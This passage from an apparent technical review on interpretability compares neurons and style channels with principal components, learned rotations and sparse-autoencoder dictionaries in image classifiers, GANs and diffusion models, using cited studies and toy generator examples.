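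In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method to find better directions. They grouped the activation vectors of an early ResNet50 layer into clusters and took a direction from each cluster. By an automated similarity measure, the five images that most activated such a direction were more alike than the five that most activated a typical neuron. The cluster directions also did better than the half of the neurons that scored above the median.

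This evidence is weaker. In an earlier experiment, the measure agreed only moderately with people's choices. Its area under the curve was at most 0.71, and guessing gives 0.5. Clustering also groups similar activation vectors by design, so similar top images are likely.

### Comparing neurons with other directions by human judgement

Principal components are another set of rotated axes. The first is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, asked 22 people to compare these components with the neurons of AlexNet.

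For each neuron or component, participants saw two rows of images, one ordered along the axis and the other in random order. They had to pick the row with a coherent transition from left to right. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, most noticeably in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

This test avoids the main weakness of the 2013 comparison because it uses examples from all along the axis, not just its far end. But a row can change smoothly in brightness or overall colour, so people could sort it correctly without finding a distinct concept such as "door".

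Dey and colleagues also found that 42 principal components accounted for 80 percent of the variance in the first fully connected layer, while 2,782 neurons were needed to account for the same share. Principal components are bound to have an advantage here because they are defined as the axes that concentrate variance most, but the size of the gap shows that most of the variation runs along directions that combine many neurons. In most layers, ablating the highest-variance components also reduced classification accuracy more than ablating the highest-variance neurons.

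However, high variance doesn't reliably identify separate concepts. In Generators A and B, trees and doors are independent and equally common, so the activations vary by the same amount in every direction. Principal component analysis would therefore give no basis for preferring A's tree and door axes to B's mixed ones.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison with 481 participants. They took 80 neurons from each of two classifiers and found a related direction for each neuron by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to the 300 images that activated it most. This method describes activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns. Of the ten patterns it produced for each neuron, they kept the one that was most often the strongest.

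Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction, and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. The first experiment was flawed because if all the contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, a participant could succeed by choosing the image without a monkey. In the later experiments, the researchers matched the kinds of object in the two groups.

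| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched object types | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched object types | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so people understood the neurons fairly well and the learned directions somewhat better. This advantage was larger in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues also checked that the classifiers' decisions were at least as sensitive to the learned directions as to the neurons.

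They then measured how concentrated each learned direction was on a few neurons, from 0 for equal weights on all neurons to 1 for a single neuron. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, while a direction with random weights would score about 0.2. The more recognisable directions are therefore closer to the neuron axes than random directions are, but do not coincide with them, although the factorisation method tends to produce concentrated directions anyway.

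### How to rotate a generator's readings

All these networks are classifiers, and nobody appears to have published the same rotation test on the hidden units of a GAN or a diffusion model.

The closest comparison for GANs is in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020), which compares the coordinate axes of the random input with random perpendicular directions, using ratings from eleven people and a network that predicts which direction changed an image. But as *GANSpace* (2020) points out, the input's distribution is the same in all directions, so its coordinate axes are equivalent to random ones. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) had 16 people rate directions learned inside a diffusion model. Those ratings measure how understandable the learned directions are, not whether the layer's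 own units are easier to understand than a rotated set.

We can't predict from the classifier results how a generator will behave. The leaky ReLU in Progressive GANs leaves fewer exact zeros than a ReLU. Like ConvNeXt's block outputs, the running total in a diffusion transformer has no ReLU, but the transformer's adaptive scales still distinguish the unit axes from other directions.

Researchers could run the test on a generator as follows:

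1. Choose a layer and decide whether to read it before or after its nonlinearity. For a diffusion model, also choose the denoising step.
2. Generate a large set of images and save the activation vectors together with a segmentation of each image.
3. Draw a random rotation Q and multiply every saved activation vector by it, using the same Q for all locations and images.
4. Name the rotated axes with the procedure used for the units, including a new choice of thresholds, and record all the scores.
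5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many full and partial rotations.
6. Learn a rotation from one set of images, then compare it with the units and the random rotations on another set.

Rotating the units changes only the saved readings, so the researchers need to generate and segment the images just once. They should also repeat the test after scaling every unit to the same variance. Otherwise a few highly variable units would dominate most of the rotated axes, and those axes would match the same few concepts for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

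If the units beat the random rotations but not the learned one, the names fit the unit axes better than chance, but a better set of axes exists. A tie with the random rotations would mean that the names fit the unit axes no better than random ones.

We can try this on Generator A, whose units are (t, d). A 45-degree rotation turns the readings into

((t − d)/√2, (t + d)/√2),

which are exactly the units of Generator B. Generator A still draws every picture from its tree and door units, but someone who sees only the rotated readings can no longer tell it from B. Before the rotation, the units match "tree" and "door" perfectly. Afterwards, both axes narrowly fail GAN Dissection's accuracy requirement, just as B's units do. The number of clean detectors falls from two to none. Applying the opposite rotation to Generator B's readings raises it from none to two.

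The looser rule in *Network Dissection* would miss this, because both rotated axes have an IoU far above 0.04. It would still count two matching axes, and perhaps two distinct concepts, depending on how it broke the tie between "tree" and "door" for the second axis. Step 4 therefore records all the scores, not just a count.

A smaller rotation is even harder to detect. Turning A's axes by 22.5 degrees gives these readings:

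| Scene | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | 0 | 0 |
| Tree only | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Door only | −0.38 | 0.92 |
| Tree and door | 0.54 | 1.31 |

With a threshold of 0.5, axis 1 still marks exactly the scenes with a tree, and axis 2 exactly those with a door, so both have a perfect IoU although both are mixtures. The correlation between each axis and its concept does change with the tilt, falling from 1 to 0.92 at 22.5 degrees and to 0.71 at 45 degrees. A rotation test on a real generator should therefore report correlations as well as IoU.

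The learned rotation in step 6 needs a similar precaution. A simple way to look for sparse axes is to minimise the sum of the absolute readings. Over the four scenes, this sum is 4 on A's axes and 4.24 on B's, so the lower sum correctly identifies the tree and door axes. But halfway between them the sum is 4.46, so a search that started from B's units and accepted only improvements would stay at those units, and we would wrongly conclude that they were the best axes. Also starting the search from many random rotations would avoid this mistake.

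## Comparing channels with other directions in the same GAN

People who want to edit generated images need a slider that ages a face without changing who it is, whether it adjusts one unit or five hundred. Since about 2019 they have searched trained GANs for such sliders. Some looked for combinations of units and others for single channels, so we can partly compare the two.

### Searching for directions

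*GANSpace* uses principal components. For StyleGAN, it computes them from the 512-number vectors w that many random inputs z produce. An edit adds some amount x of a component v:

w′ = w + xv.

BigGAN has no w, so the method finds components in the activations of an early layer and then uses linear regression to find the change in z that corresponds to each one.

In a StyleGAN2 trained on portraits, the first component mostly changed apparent gender, and the second changed both apparent gender and head rotation. Applying the second edit to only the first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender. Across all the models, only about the first 20 components changed pose, viewpoint or layout. When the researchers fixed the first eight components of a cat picture and randomised the other 504, the cat kept its pose while its coat and background changed. When they fixed eight random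 directions instead, almost nothing in the picture stayed the same.

The components therefore separate pose from appearance much better than random directions do. But they mix concepts that occur together in the training photographs. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* instead trains directions to have effects that are easy to tell apart. At each training step, the method:

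1. picks a direction aₖ and a step size ε between −6 and 6
2. generates one picture from z and another from z + εaₖ
3. has a second network, the reconstructor, guess k and ε from the two pictures
4. adjusts both the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the error in k plus a quarter of the error in ε.

One direction found in BigGAN turned the background white and left the main object alone. The eleven raters also judged what share of directions had a consistent effect on a single, easily interpreted factor:

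| Generator | Random directions | Input axes | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BigGAN | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

BigGAN's input axes did far better than random directions, although its random input has the same distribution in every direction. This is probably because this version of BigGAN splits its input into blocks and sends each block to a different layer, so an axis directly affects one layer while a random direction affects them all. The network's design can therefore make some input axes special, though these axes are not hidden units.

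Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs*, worked directly on the hidden activations and found separate principal directions for the channels and for the rows and columns of the grid. The channel directions mostly changed colour and lighting, while the row and column directions mostly changed pose and shape.

The other method, PandA, learns parts and appearances together. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PANDA*, write a layer's activations as a matrix X with one row per channel and one column per location. They look for a matrix A, whose columns are appearance directions, and a matrix P, whose columns mark parts of the picture, that minimise

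Σ ‖X − AAᵀXPPᵀ‖², with no negative entries in P.

The sum covers many generated pictures. To edit a picture, the method adds an appearance direction to the activations at the locations of a chosen part. It found a "background" direction in all five generators tested, including the Progressive GAN, the type in which Bau and colleagues found object units. Adding this direction at an object's location replaced the object with suitable background. Other directions corresponded to sky and skin.

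However, this objective can't distinguish one set of appearance axes from a rotated set. If Q is a rotation, replacing A with AQ leaves the error unchanged, because AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. Training therefore finds the space that the appearance directions span, but the particular axes depend on the starting point. PandA computes that starting point much as one computes principal components. A recognisable "background" direction shows that a good direction need not be a channel, but the method does not establish a rival set of natural axes.

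### From 512 numbers to 9,088 style values

The strongest evidence that channels are a GAN's natural basis comes from *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020). The paper studies StyleGAN2, which has a separate control for each channel.

Like the original StyleGAN, it turns z into w and then uses a separate affine map for each layer to turn w into a list of style values:

s = Mw + b.

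A generator of 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images has 26 of these maps. Each produces between 32 and 512 style values, and together they produce 9,088. Of these, 6,048 control the channels that carry the image from layer to layer, and 3,040 control the steps that convert channels into red, green and blue.

A style value is not itself a unit's activity but a multiplier for it. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, build the multiplier into the next convolution. If cᵢⱼ is the weight from channel i to channel j (leaving out positions within the filter), the network computes

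c′ᵢⱼ = sᵢcᵢⱼ and then c″ᵢⱼ = c′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢ c′ᵢⱼ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. The second step keeps the output at a steady size. Doubling every style value in such a layer would change almost nothing, because only their relative sizes matter. Doubling one makes its channel count for more and the others for slightly less.

The multipliers act on each channel separately and change from picture to picture, so they give the channel axes a special role, as the adaptive scales do in diffusion transformers. Wu and colleagues tested whether people can interpret the GAN's channel axes.

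### Scoring the axes

They used three scores, which *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines. First, a regressor learns to predict K attributes, such as gray hair or lipstick, from the values on L axes. Let Rᵢⱼ be the share of attribute j's prediction that depends on axis i, with the shares for each attribute adding up to 1.

- Disentanglement is high if each axis helps to predict only one attribute. For axis i, let Pᵢⱼ be Rᵢⱼ divided by the sum of row i. The score is 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, and the overall score gives more weight to axes that matter more.
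- Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one axis. For attribute j, the score is 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ, averaged over attributes.
- Informativeness measures how accurately the regressor predicts the attributes.

Generator A scores 1 for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, because one unit gives the tree and the other gives the door. Generator B has the same values rotated by 45 degrees. It still scores 1 for informativeness, but it scores 0 for disentanglement and completeness because both units matter equally for both objects.

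Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 portraits with StyleGAN2 and scored them with 40 classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough and, for each one, used only the clearest examples, the top and bottom 2 percent.

| Space | Axes | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, the random input | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W, the intermediate vector | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
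| S, the style values | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The network computes the style values s from w, so they can't contain any information about the picture that w lacks. The small rise in informativeness must therefore reflect how easily the regressors can use that information. The other two scores rise much more, and Wu and colleagues concluded that S is the most disentangled of the three spaces.

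### What single style channels control

Wu and colleagues also examined which part of the picture each channel changes. They computed how sensitive each location was to a style value, marked the most sensitive locations, and compared them with a segmentation of the picture into regions such as hair and mouth. They counted a channel as local if the same kind of region had the largest overlap in most of 1,000 pictures, and did so at least twice as often as any other kind.

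In the portrait model, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31 percent) passed, and the largest shares of these acted on clothes and hair. Only 15 percent passed for cars and 8 percent for bedrooms. None of the 3,040 colour-conversion channels was local. The portrait share may be higher because the faces are aligned in the training photographs, so a channel that always acts on the same part of the frame could be counted as a "hair" or "clothes" channel.

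Locality doesn't guarantee a clear meaning either. The researchers judged that 17 of the 20 most local hair channels had a meaningful effect, but only 6 of the 20 most local eye channels did. The best cases were very specific, with different channels around the ear controlling its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

They then searched for single channels that controlled 26 chosen attributes. For each attribute, they ranked the channels by how consistently their values differed from average in 1,000 clear examples, and inspected the top 30 by eye. They found at least one such channel for 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick and gray hair, though the one for earrings also affected gender. They found none for the other ten, such as "young" and "chubby". Changing a person's age required several channels, because separate channels controlled wrinkles, glasses and gray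 hair.

For gender, gray hair and lipstick, they compared single channels with directions in W from GANSpace and from a method that learns from labelled pictures. They scaled each edit to change the target classifier's output by the same amount, then measured how much other attributes changed. The single channels changed other attributes the least in all three cases. This is better evidence than the scores because it tests the effects of edits at matched strength. But the GANSpace directions typically change all the channels of one or several layers, and the other method's directions affect every layer, so the test doesn't systematically compare a channel with other directions in its own layer.

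### Many directions in a small space

The comparison between S and W has a weakness in its number of axes. Each style value is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in w, plus a constant:

sᵢ = mᵢ·w + bᵢ.

Each style value therefore measures w along a direction mᵢ. Wu and colleagues compared 512 axes with 9,088 directions in the same 512-dimensional space, and the larger set had more chances of a good match.

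Suppose, for example, that we keep Generator B's two units and add two readings, (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₂ − u₁)/√2, which equal t and d. A regressor fitted to use few inputs will use only the new readings. Disentanglement and completeness then rise from 0 to 1, although the generator is the same.

The formula for completeness also depends on the number of axes. An attribute that depends equally on m of L axes scores 1 − log m/log L. If m is 10, the score is 0.63 with 512 axes and 0.75 with 9,088. Adding 8,576 useless constant axes to W would raise its completeness from 0.57 to 0.71, almost halfway to the 0.87 for S.

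The formula accounts for only part of the difference. A score of 0.57 with 512 axes corresponds to an even spread over about 15 axes, while 0.87 with 9,088 axes corresponds to about 3. Eastwood and colleagues recommend reporting a representation's size along with the other scores, because they found that larger representations tend to be easier to use.

No published score shows whether 9,088 random directions would do as well as the style channels, but geometry gives a rough idea. Suppose an attribute has its own direction in a 512-dimensional space. The best match among 512 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with it, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best among 9,088 has about 0.17. If the important variation lies in only 20 dimensions, the figures are about 0.65 and 0.75. Having 18 times as many random directions therefore helps only modestly, so a large advantage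 for S would probably come from the particular directions that training produced.

Wu and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to an equal comparison. They gave each of the generator's 18 layers a separate random w. The resulting space, called W+, has 9,216 axes, slightly more than S.

| Space | Axes | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W+ | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
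| S | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

S still scores better than W+, which has a similar number of axes. Its completeness score is equivalent to spreading each attribute over about 6 axes, compared with about 27 for W+. S leads W+ in disentanglement by 0.09, compared with its lead of 0.21 over W, but the W+ experiment used different pictures and only 25 attributes, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the number of axes.

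This second experiment also has problems. Mixing unrelated w vectors produced less natural portraits, which the classifiers may have misjudged. Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, tried the same procedure on StyleGAN3 and considered the scores unreliable. In addition, W+ has 512 axes in the last layer, but the network computes only 64 style values from them, so most directions in that part of W+ have no effect on the picture.

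A cleaner test would rotate the style values within each list, replacing s with Qs. This would preserve the number of axes, their layers and the information they contain. If the original style channels scored much higher than many such rotations, the number of directions could not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues did not report this comparison. The regressors would also have to be set up carefully, because *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) warns that the decision-tree version of these scores is very sensitive to settings such as tree depth, especially with more axes.

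The argument about numbers applies to reading the style values, not to changing them. An experimenter can change each of the 9,088 values separately, but in normal use they all depend on the same 512 numbers. Changing one value alone therefore usually gives a combination that no single w could produce. When Wu and colleagues fitted real photographs by adjusting the style values directly, the copies were more accurate than those fitted in W or W+, but later edits to them looked less natural. So a clean single-channel edit shows what the channel can do, but the generator normally changes many channels together.

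### Channels against the best directions

PandA's directions produced more local edits than style channels did. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues measured this on 10,000 edited portraits by dividing the change outside the target region by the change inside it, so a lower ratio means a more local edit.

| Edit | *GANSpace* | Style channels | PandA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 2.80 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Nose | 4.89 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
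| Open mouth | 3.25 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| Smile | 2.44 | 2.06 | 1.05 |

But PandA applies its direction only at the locations of the chosen part, whereas a style value scales its channel across the whole picture. The locality may therefore come from the mask rather than the direction. Changing a single unit under the same mask would test whether it does. The masks are also so strict that removing a tree leaves its shadow behind.

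People preferred style channels in a different comparison, a user study in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022). The paper reports that its directions in S scored 49 percent higher for disentanglement than the closest competitor. The competitors were GANSpace and SeFa, a method from *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) that computes directions from the generator's weights. In StyleGAN2, SeFa chooses the directions in W that change the style values most in total. Rotating the style values wouldn't change that total, so SeFa doesn't depend on the channel axes, and its results don't show whether a rotated direction in S would work as well as a channel.

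Alaluf and colleagues repeated the scoring on StyleGAN3, whose S has 9,894 dimensions. For a model trained on aligned faces, disentanglement was 0.47 in W and 0.89 in S, and completeness was 0.43 in W and 0.76 in S. The result holds for a later design, but S again has many more axes than W. They also used text descriptions to find editing directions in S, without restricting each direction to one channel. These edits preserved backgrounds and identities much better than edits in W and W+, so some of the advantage of editing in S does not depend on using a single channel.

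*Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) describes more single channels with clear effects. Its researchers found, by manual inspection, channels in a generator of monkey faces that open the mouth or change the direction of the eyes. *Generative Fields* (2025) found that a few style channels produced most of the effect when changing pose and expression in human faces, and that the same channels recurred across edits. Both results fit a middle position, in which channels are much better axes than arbitrary mixtures of them, but many concepts need several channels.

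Principal components also remain in use. *DragGANSpace* (2025) used them in W+ to speed up image editing and to control matched dog and cat generators. But *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) used a different method because many GANSpace directions still mix several concepts.

Researchers have also begun to apply the GAN results to diffusion models. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) takes interpretable directions from StyleSpace and maps them to paths through a diffusion model's activation space. The paths depend on the local geometry of that space, so the same edit need not follow one fixed direction. Two generators can therefore make the same edit without having matching channels for it.

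## Comparing neurons with learned dictionaries in diffusion models

A layer in superposition has more features than axes, so no rotation of the axes can give each feature its own. Researchers who study diffusion models have therefore looked for dictionaries, which are lists of more directions than the layer has axes. They usually learn a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and a few have compared its directions with single neurons.

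### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train an SAE, researchers save millions of activation vectors from a finished network and adjust a second, much smaller network until it can rebuild them. For an activation vector r, the SAE computes

s = σ(W_enc(r − b) + c) and r̂ = W_dec s + b.

The first formula, the encoder, turns the n numbers in r into m values, where m is usually several times larger than n. The function σ sets most of these values to zero. The second formula, the decoder, rebuilds r as a weighted sum of directions, which are the columns of W_dec. Each column is one dictionary entry, and researchers call an entry together with its value a feature.

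Training minimises a loss, which Leask and colleagues write (leaving out a helper term that revives inactive entries) as

‖r − r̂‖² + λS(s).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the number or size of the active values, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, an SAE with enough entries could rebuild every vector along almost any set of axes, and the loss would not favour meaningful ones. Many recent SAEs, called TopK SAEs, replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to zero.

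Superposition is the main reason to expect better candidates from a dictionary than from the neurons. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, five features share two units, but an SAE with five entries can have a direction for each feature. The encoder's constant c can suppress the interference between neighbouring directions, so when a single feature is present, only that feature's entry is active.

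An SAE can also correct a simple tilt, such as the one in Generator B, whose units mix trees and doors. A two-entry SAE trained on B's units would find the tree direction (0.71, 0.71) and the door direction (−0.71, 0.71), because they describe the four scenes with four non-zero values in total, while B's own units need five. Trained on Generator A, it would find A's units. For both generators, the SAE's two values would be t and d.

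The loss used to train a dictionary doesn't depend on the unit axes. If we rotate all activation vectors by R, we can replace W_enc with W_encR⁻¹, W_dec with RW_dec and b with Rb, and get the same feature values and the same reconstruction error. We therefore can't infer from a good dictionary whether a generator's units are special unless we also check how the dictionary's directions align with those units.

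### Editing SDXL Turbo with features and with neurons

SDXL Turbo is a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that makes a picture in one to four denoising steps. The prompt influences the picture through 11 transformer blocks in the model's U-Net. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the four blocks that affected the picture most. At each location, a block adds an update of 1,280 numbers, which its SAE reconstructs using 160 of 5,120 features.

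To compare features with neurons, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt. In one pair, the first prompt asked for a pig and the second for a bunny. A segmentation model outlined both animals. The researchers then regenerated the bunny while adding the features most specific to the pig and subtracting those most specific to the bunny, which produced a blend of the two. They repeated this with neurons instead of features. The test covered nine kinds of edit and 296 pairs. They measured how much the picture changed and how well it matched the new prompt.

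For the same amount of change, features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did in every kind of edit except deleting an object. A common failure in deletion edits was that the object moved to another spot.

This is the most direct comparison of neurons and dictionary features in a diffusion model, but it doesn't quite compare two sets of axes for the same layer. The neurons were the 51,200 hidden units of the MLP layers inside each block. The features describe the block's whole update, which also includes the attention layers' contribution, so they could reflect information that was absent from the neurons. A closer test would compare the features with the 1,280 channels of the update itself and with random rotations of those channels.

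Surkov and colleagues also tried copying the whole difference between the two updates inside the outlined area, without splitting it into features. This was highly effective, and the SAE came closer to matching it as they transferred more features. A method therefore scores well on the benchmark mostly by moving the right information, which doesn't require any particular axes. The features add finer control, because an editor can move a few of them and leave the rest.

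The dictionaries did show that different blocks handle different kinds of edit. Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from one late block, and most of those selected for other edits came from the block before it. The features also worked in the four-step version and in the original Stable Diffusion XL without retraining.

### Features and neurons in Flux

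Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, studied FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. Their main SAE has 64,000 entries, 64 of which are active at a time, and reads the running total at layer 18, about halfway through the model's parameters.

Their early attempts left more than 99 percent of the entries permanently inactive. A few dozen directions held most of the variance, so the SAE could greatly reduce its error by describing little else. The researchers were puzzled to find that these directions lined up with single channels, which are probably related to the huge channels that Gan and colleagues found in Flux. Rescaling the activations so that no direction dominated brought the inactive share below 30 percent. In this layer, then, the channels with the most variance made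 it harder to find features that people could name.

To score the features, Shabalin and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an AI model, write an explanation from pictures with the active areas painted blue, then judge whether individual pictures fitted that explanation. SAE features generally scored higher than MLP neurons, but several neurons had exceptionally high scores. Those neurons covered connected areas with a consistent meaning, and the researchers think they probably contribute to the picture. A few neurons may therefore be natural parts of the generator, even if most are not.

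A second kind of dictionary, ITDA, got interpretability scores similar to the SAE's on the same layer. Its entries are actual activation vectors rather than learned directions, and the method adds a vector whenever the existing entries reconstruct it badly. Despite their similar scores, the two dictionaries divided the layer differently. On inspection, ITDA's features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the SAE had features for objects such as hats and faces.

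Adding a feature's direction to the running total often changed the picture as expected, but only if the prompt already suited the feature. An anime feature changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features was less effective and could remove only small details. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. The comparison with neurons covered interpretability but not steering.

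### Features across denoising steps

Both groups trained their SAEs on one-step generation, but most diffusion models take many steps. Much of the information in a layer at one step carries over to the next, so an SAE trained on all the steps together can use most of its dictionary entries to represent this repeated content.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove the repetition first. They record the update of a cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during generation. If aᵢ is the normalised update at point i, they use linear regression to predict it from the previous one and keep only the part that the prediction misses:

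eᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The SAE receives the first update and the five remainders e₁ to e₅ as one long vector, so each feature describes a pattern over time rather than a single direction. An object that appears at the third point and then stays shows up mainly in one remainder. The dictionary has 3,840 entries, which is three times the layer's 1,280 channels but only half the long vector's 7,680 numbers.

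Most of the resulting features act mainly at one point in generation. In 64 percent of them, at least three fifths of the effect falls on a single transition between recorded points, compared with 4 percent for an SAE trained on the unprocessed updates. One late feature responds to necklaces on display busts. The researchers also switched the prompt partway through generation and tried to identify when the switch happened from the five features that changed most. They were right 60 percent of the time, but with the ordinary SAE they did no better than chance, at 25 percent.

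The new features steered pictures about as well as those of other SAE designs. The method also worked in DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer. But Yeung and colleagues compared the features with those of other SAEs and with the full activations, not with single neurons, and they leave open what the features mean and what they cause.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*D-Scope*, 2026) took a simpler approach to multiple steps. They trained 150 SAEs on five layers each of two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Each SAE's dictionary has 18,432 entries for 1,152 channels. They reused the SANA-Sprint dictionaries in the slower, multi-step SANA model, adding the same direction at every step and adjusting only its strength.

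The method finds a feature that matches a written request. For each feature, it collects 64 image patches that activate the feature strongly and averages their positions in the space of SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text together. It then picks the feature whose average is closest to the position of the request. Searching for "red dress" tends to find a feature for dresses, so a second version subtracts the position of "dress" from that of "red dress" and searches with the difference.

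Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 edits with middle-layer dictionaries. As a reference, they used the full difference in activations between a picture of the original prompt and one of the desired result. With the subtraction, one feature from the best dictionary achieved 86 percent of the reference's improvement in both SANA-Sprint and multi-step SANA, and 78 percent in Nitro. It changed the rest of the picture more than the reference did in both SANA models, and less in Nitro.

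These figures may overstate how well the method works, because SigLIP 2 both chose the feature and scored the edit. They also don't show that dictionary features work better than neurons. A channel is also a single direction, but the main experiments didn't run the same search over the 1,152 channels.

### What people recognise

Superficial cues can raise automated scores, and Shabalin and colleagues warn that theirs may reflect something as simple as colour. Colin and colleagues relied on people's responses instead, and dictionary directions did better than neurons in all three of their experiments, although these tested image classifiers rather than generators.

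The directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers. The correlation between a direction's depth and the share of correct answers was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. ResNet50 seemed easier to understand than VGG16 when people saw directions, but there was no clear difference when they saw neurons. Colin and colleagues think that ResNet50 spreads its features over more neurons, so testing its neurons underestimates how easy it is to understand.

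The researchers didn't use SAEs, partly because SAE training is sensitive to its settings. The activations they studied also come after a ReLU and are never negative, while an SAE can learn directions that such activations can't take. They used non-negative matrix factorisation instead, which can't be applied unchanged to the residual stream of a diffusion transformer, where many values are negative. They also learned a small dictionary around each neuron rather than one for the whole layer. The experiments are good evidence that people can find learned directions clearer than neurons, but they don't show how much clearer the features of a large SAE in a generator would be.

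### Missing and composite features

Even if dictionary features are better than neurons, they may not form a canonical set, which must be unique, complete and atomic. In Leask and colleagues' example of objects with three colours and three shapes, a larger dictionary can replace the six separate colour and shape features with nine combinations, so that each object needs only one active feature instead of two.

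The same thing happens in Generator A if its SAE has a third entry. With entries for trees and doors, the scene that contains both needs two active features, and the average over the four scenes is 1. Adding an entry for "tree and door", with the direction (1, 1)/√2, reduces the average to 0.75. The values are

s₁ = ReLU(t − d), s₂ = ReLU(d − t) and s₃ = √2 · ReLU(t + d − 1),

and they rebuild every scene exactly. The sum of the values over the four scenes also falls, from 4 to 3.41. A TopK SAE that allows one active feature has to learn the third entry, since it can't otherwise rebuild the scene with both objects. Yet Generator A has no unit for the pair, and the first feature has become a detector for trees without doors.

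Leask and colleagues tested dictionaries from two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. To see whether small dictionaries are complete, they used a procedure called stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each feature in the larger SAE, find the most similar direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity.
2. If the similarity is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2), add the feature to the smaller SAE and check whether the reconstruction error falls.
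3. If the similarity is above the threshold, swap the feature for its counterparts in the smaller SAE, since adding it would count the same information twice.

Features below the similarity threshold tended to reduce the error, so they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, which had 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was also clearly higher where this feature was active.

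To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each of the first SAE's 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time.

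The parts account for only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, so their sum leaves out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. The experiment shows that many features share simpler components, but not that "Einstein" consists only of them.

The limit on active features pushes SAEs towards learning combinations of features, and Generator A shows that this pressure doesn't depend on language. Image generators also have many combinations that an SAE could learn, such as a colour with a material or an object with a background. The diffusion experiments above don't show how often SAEs learn them. Surkov and colleagues found that larger dictionaries explained more of the variance in SDXL Turbo, but the improvement could come from new features or from finer combinations of old ones.

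### Different features from the same activations

The evidence against uniqueness is more direct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same network and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds for an SAE with about 131,000 entries on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. They found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than SAEs with an ordinary penalty, even when equally few features were active.

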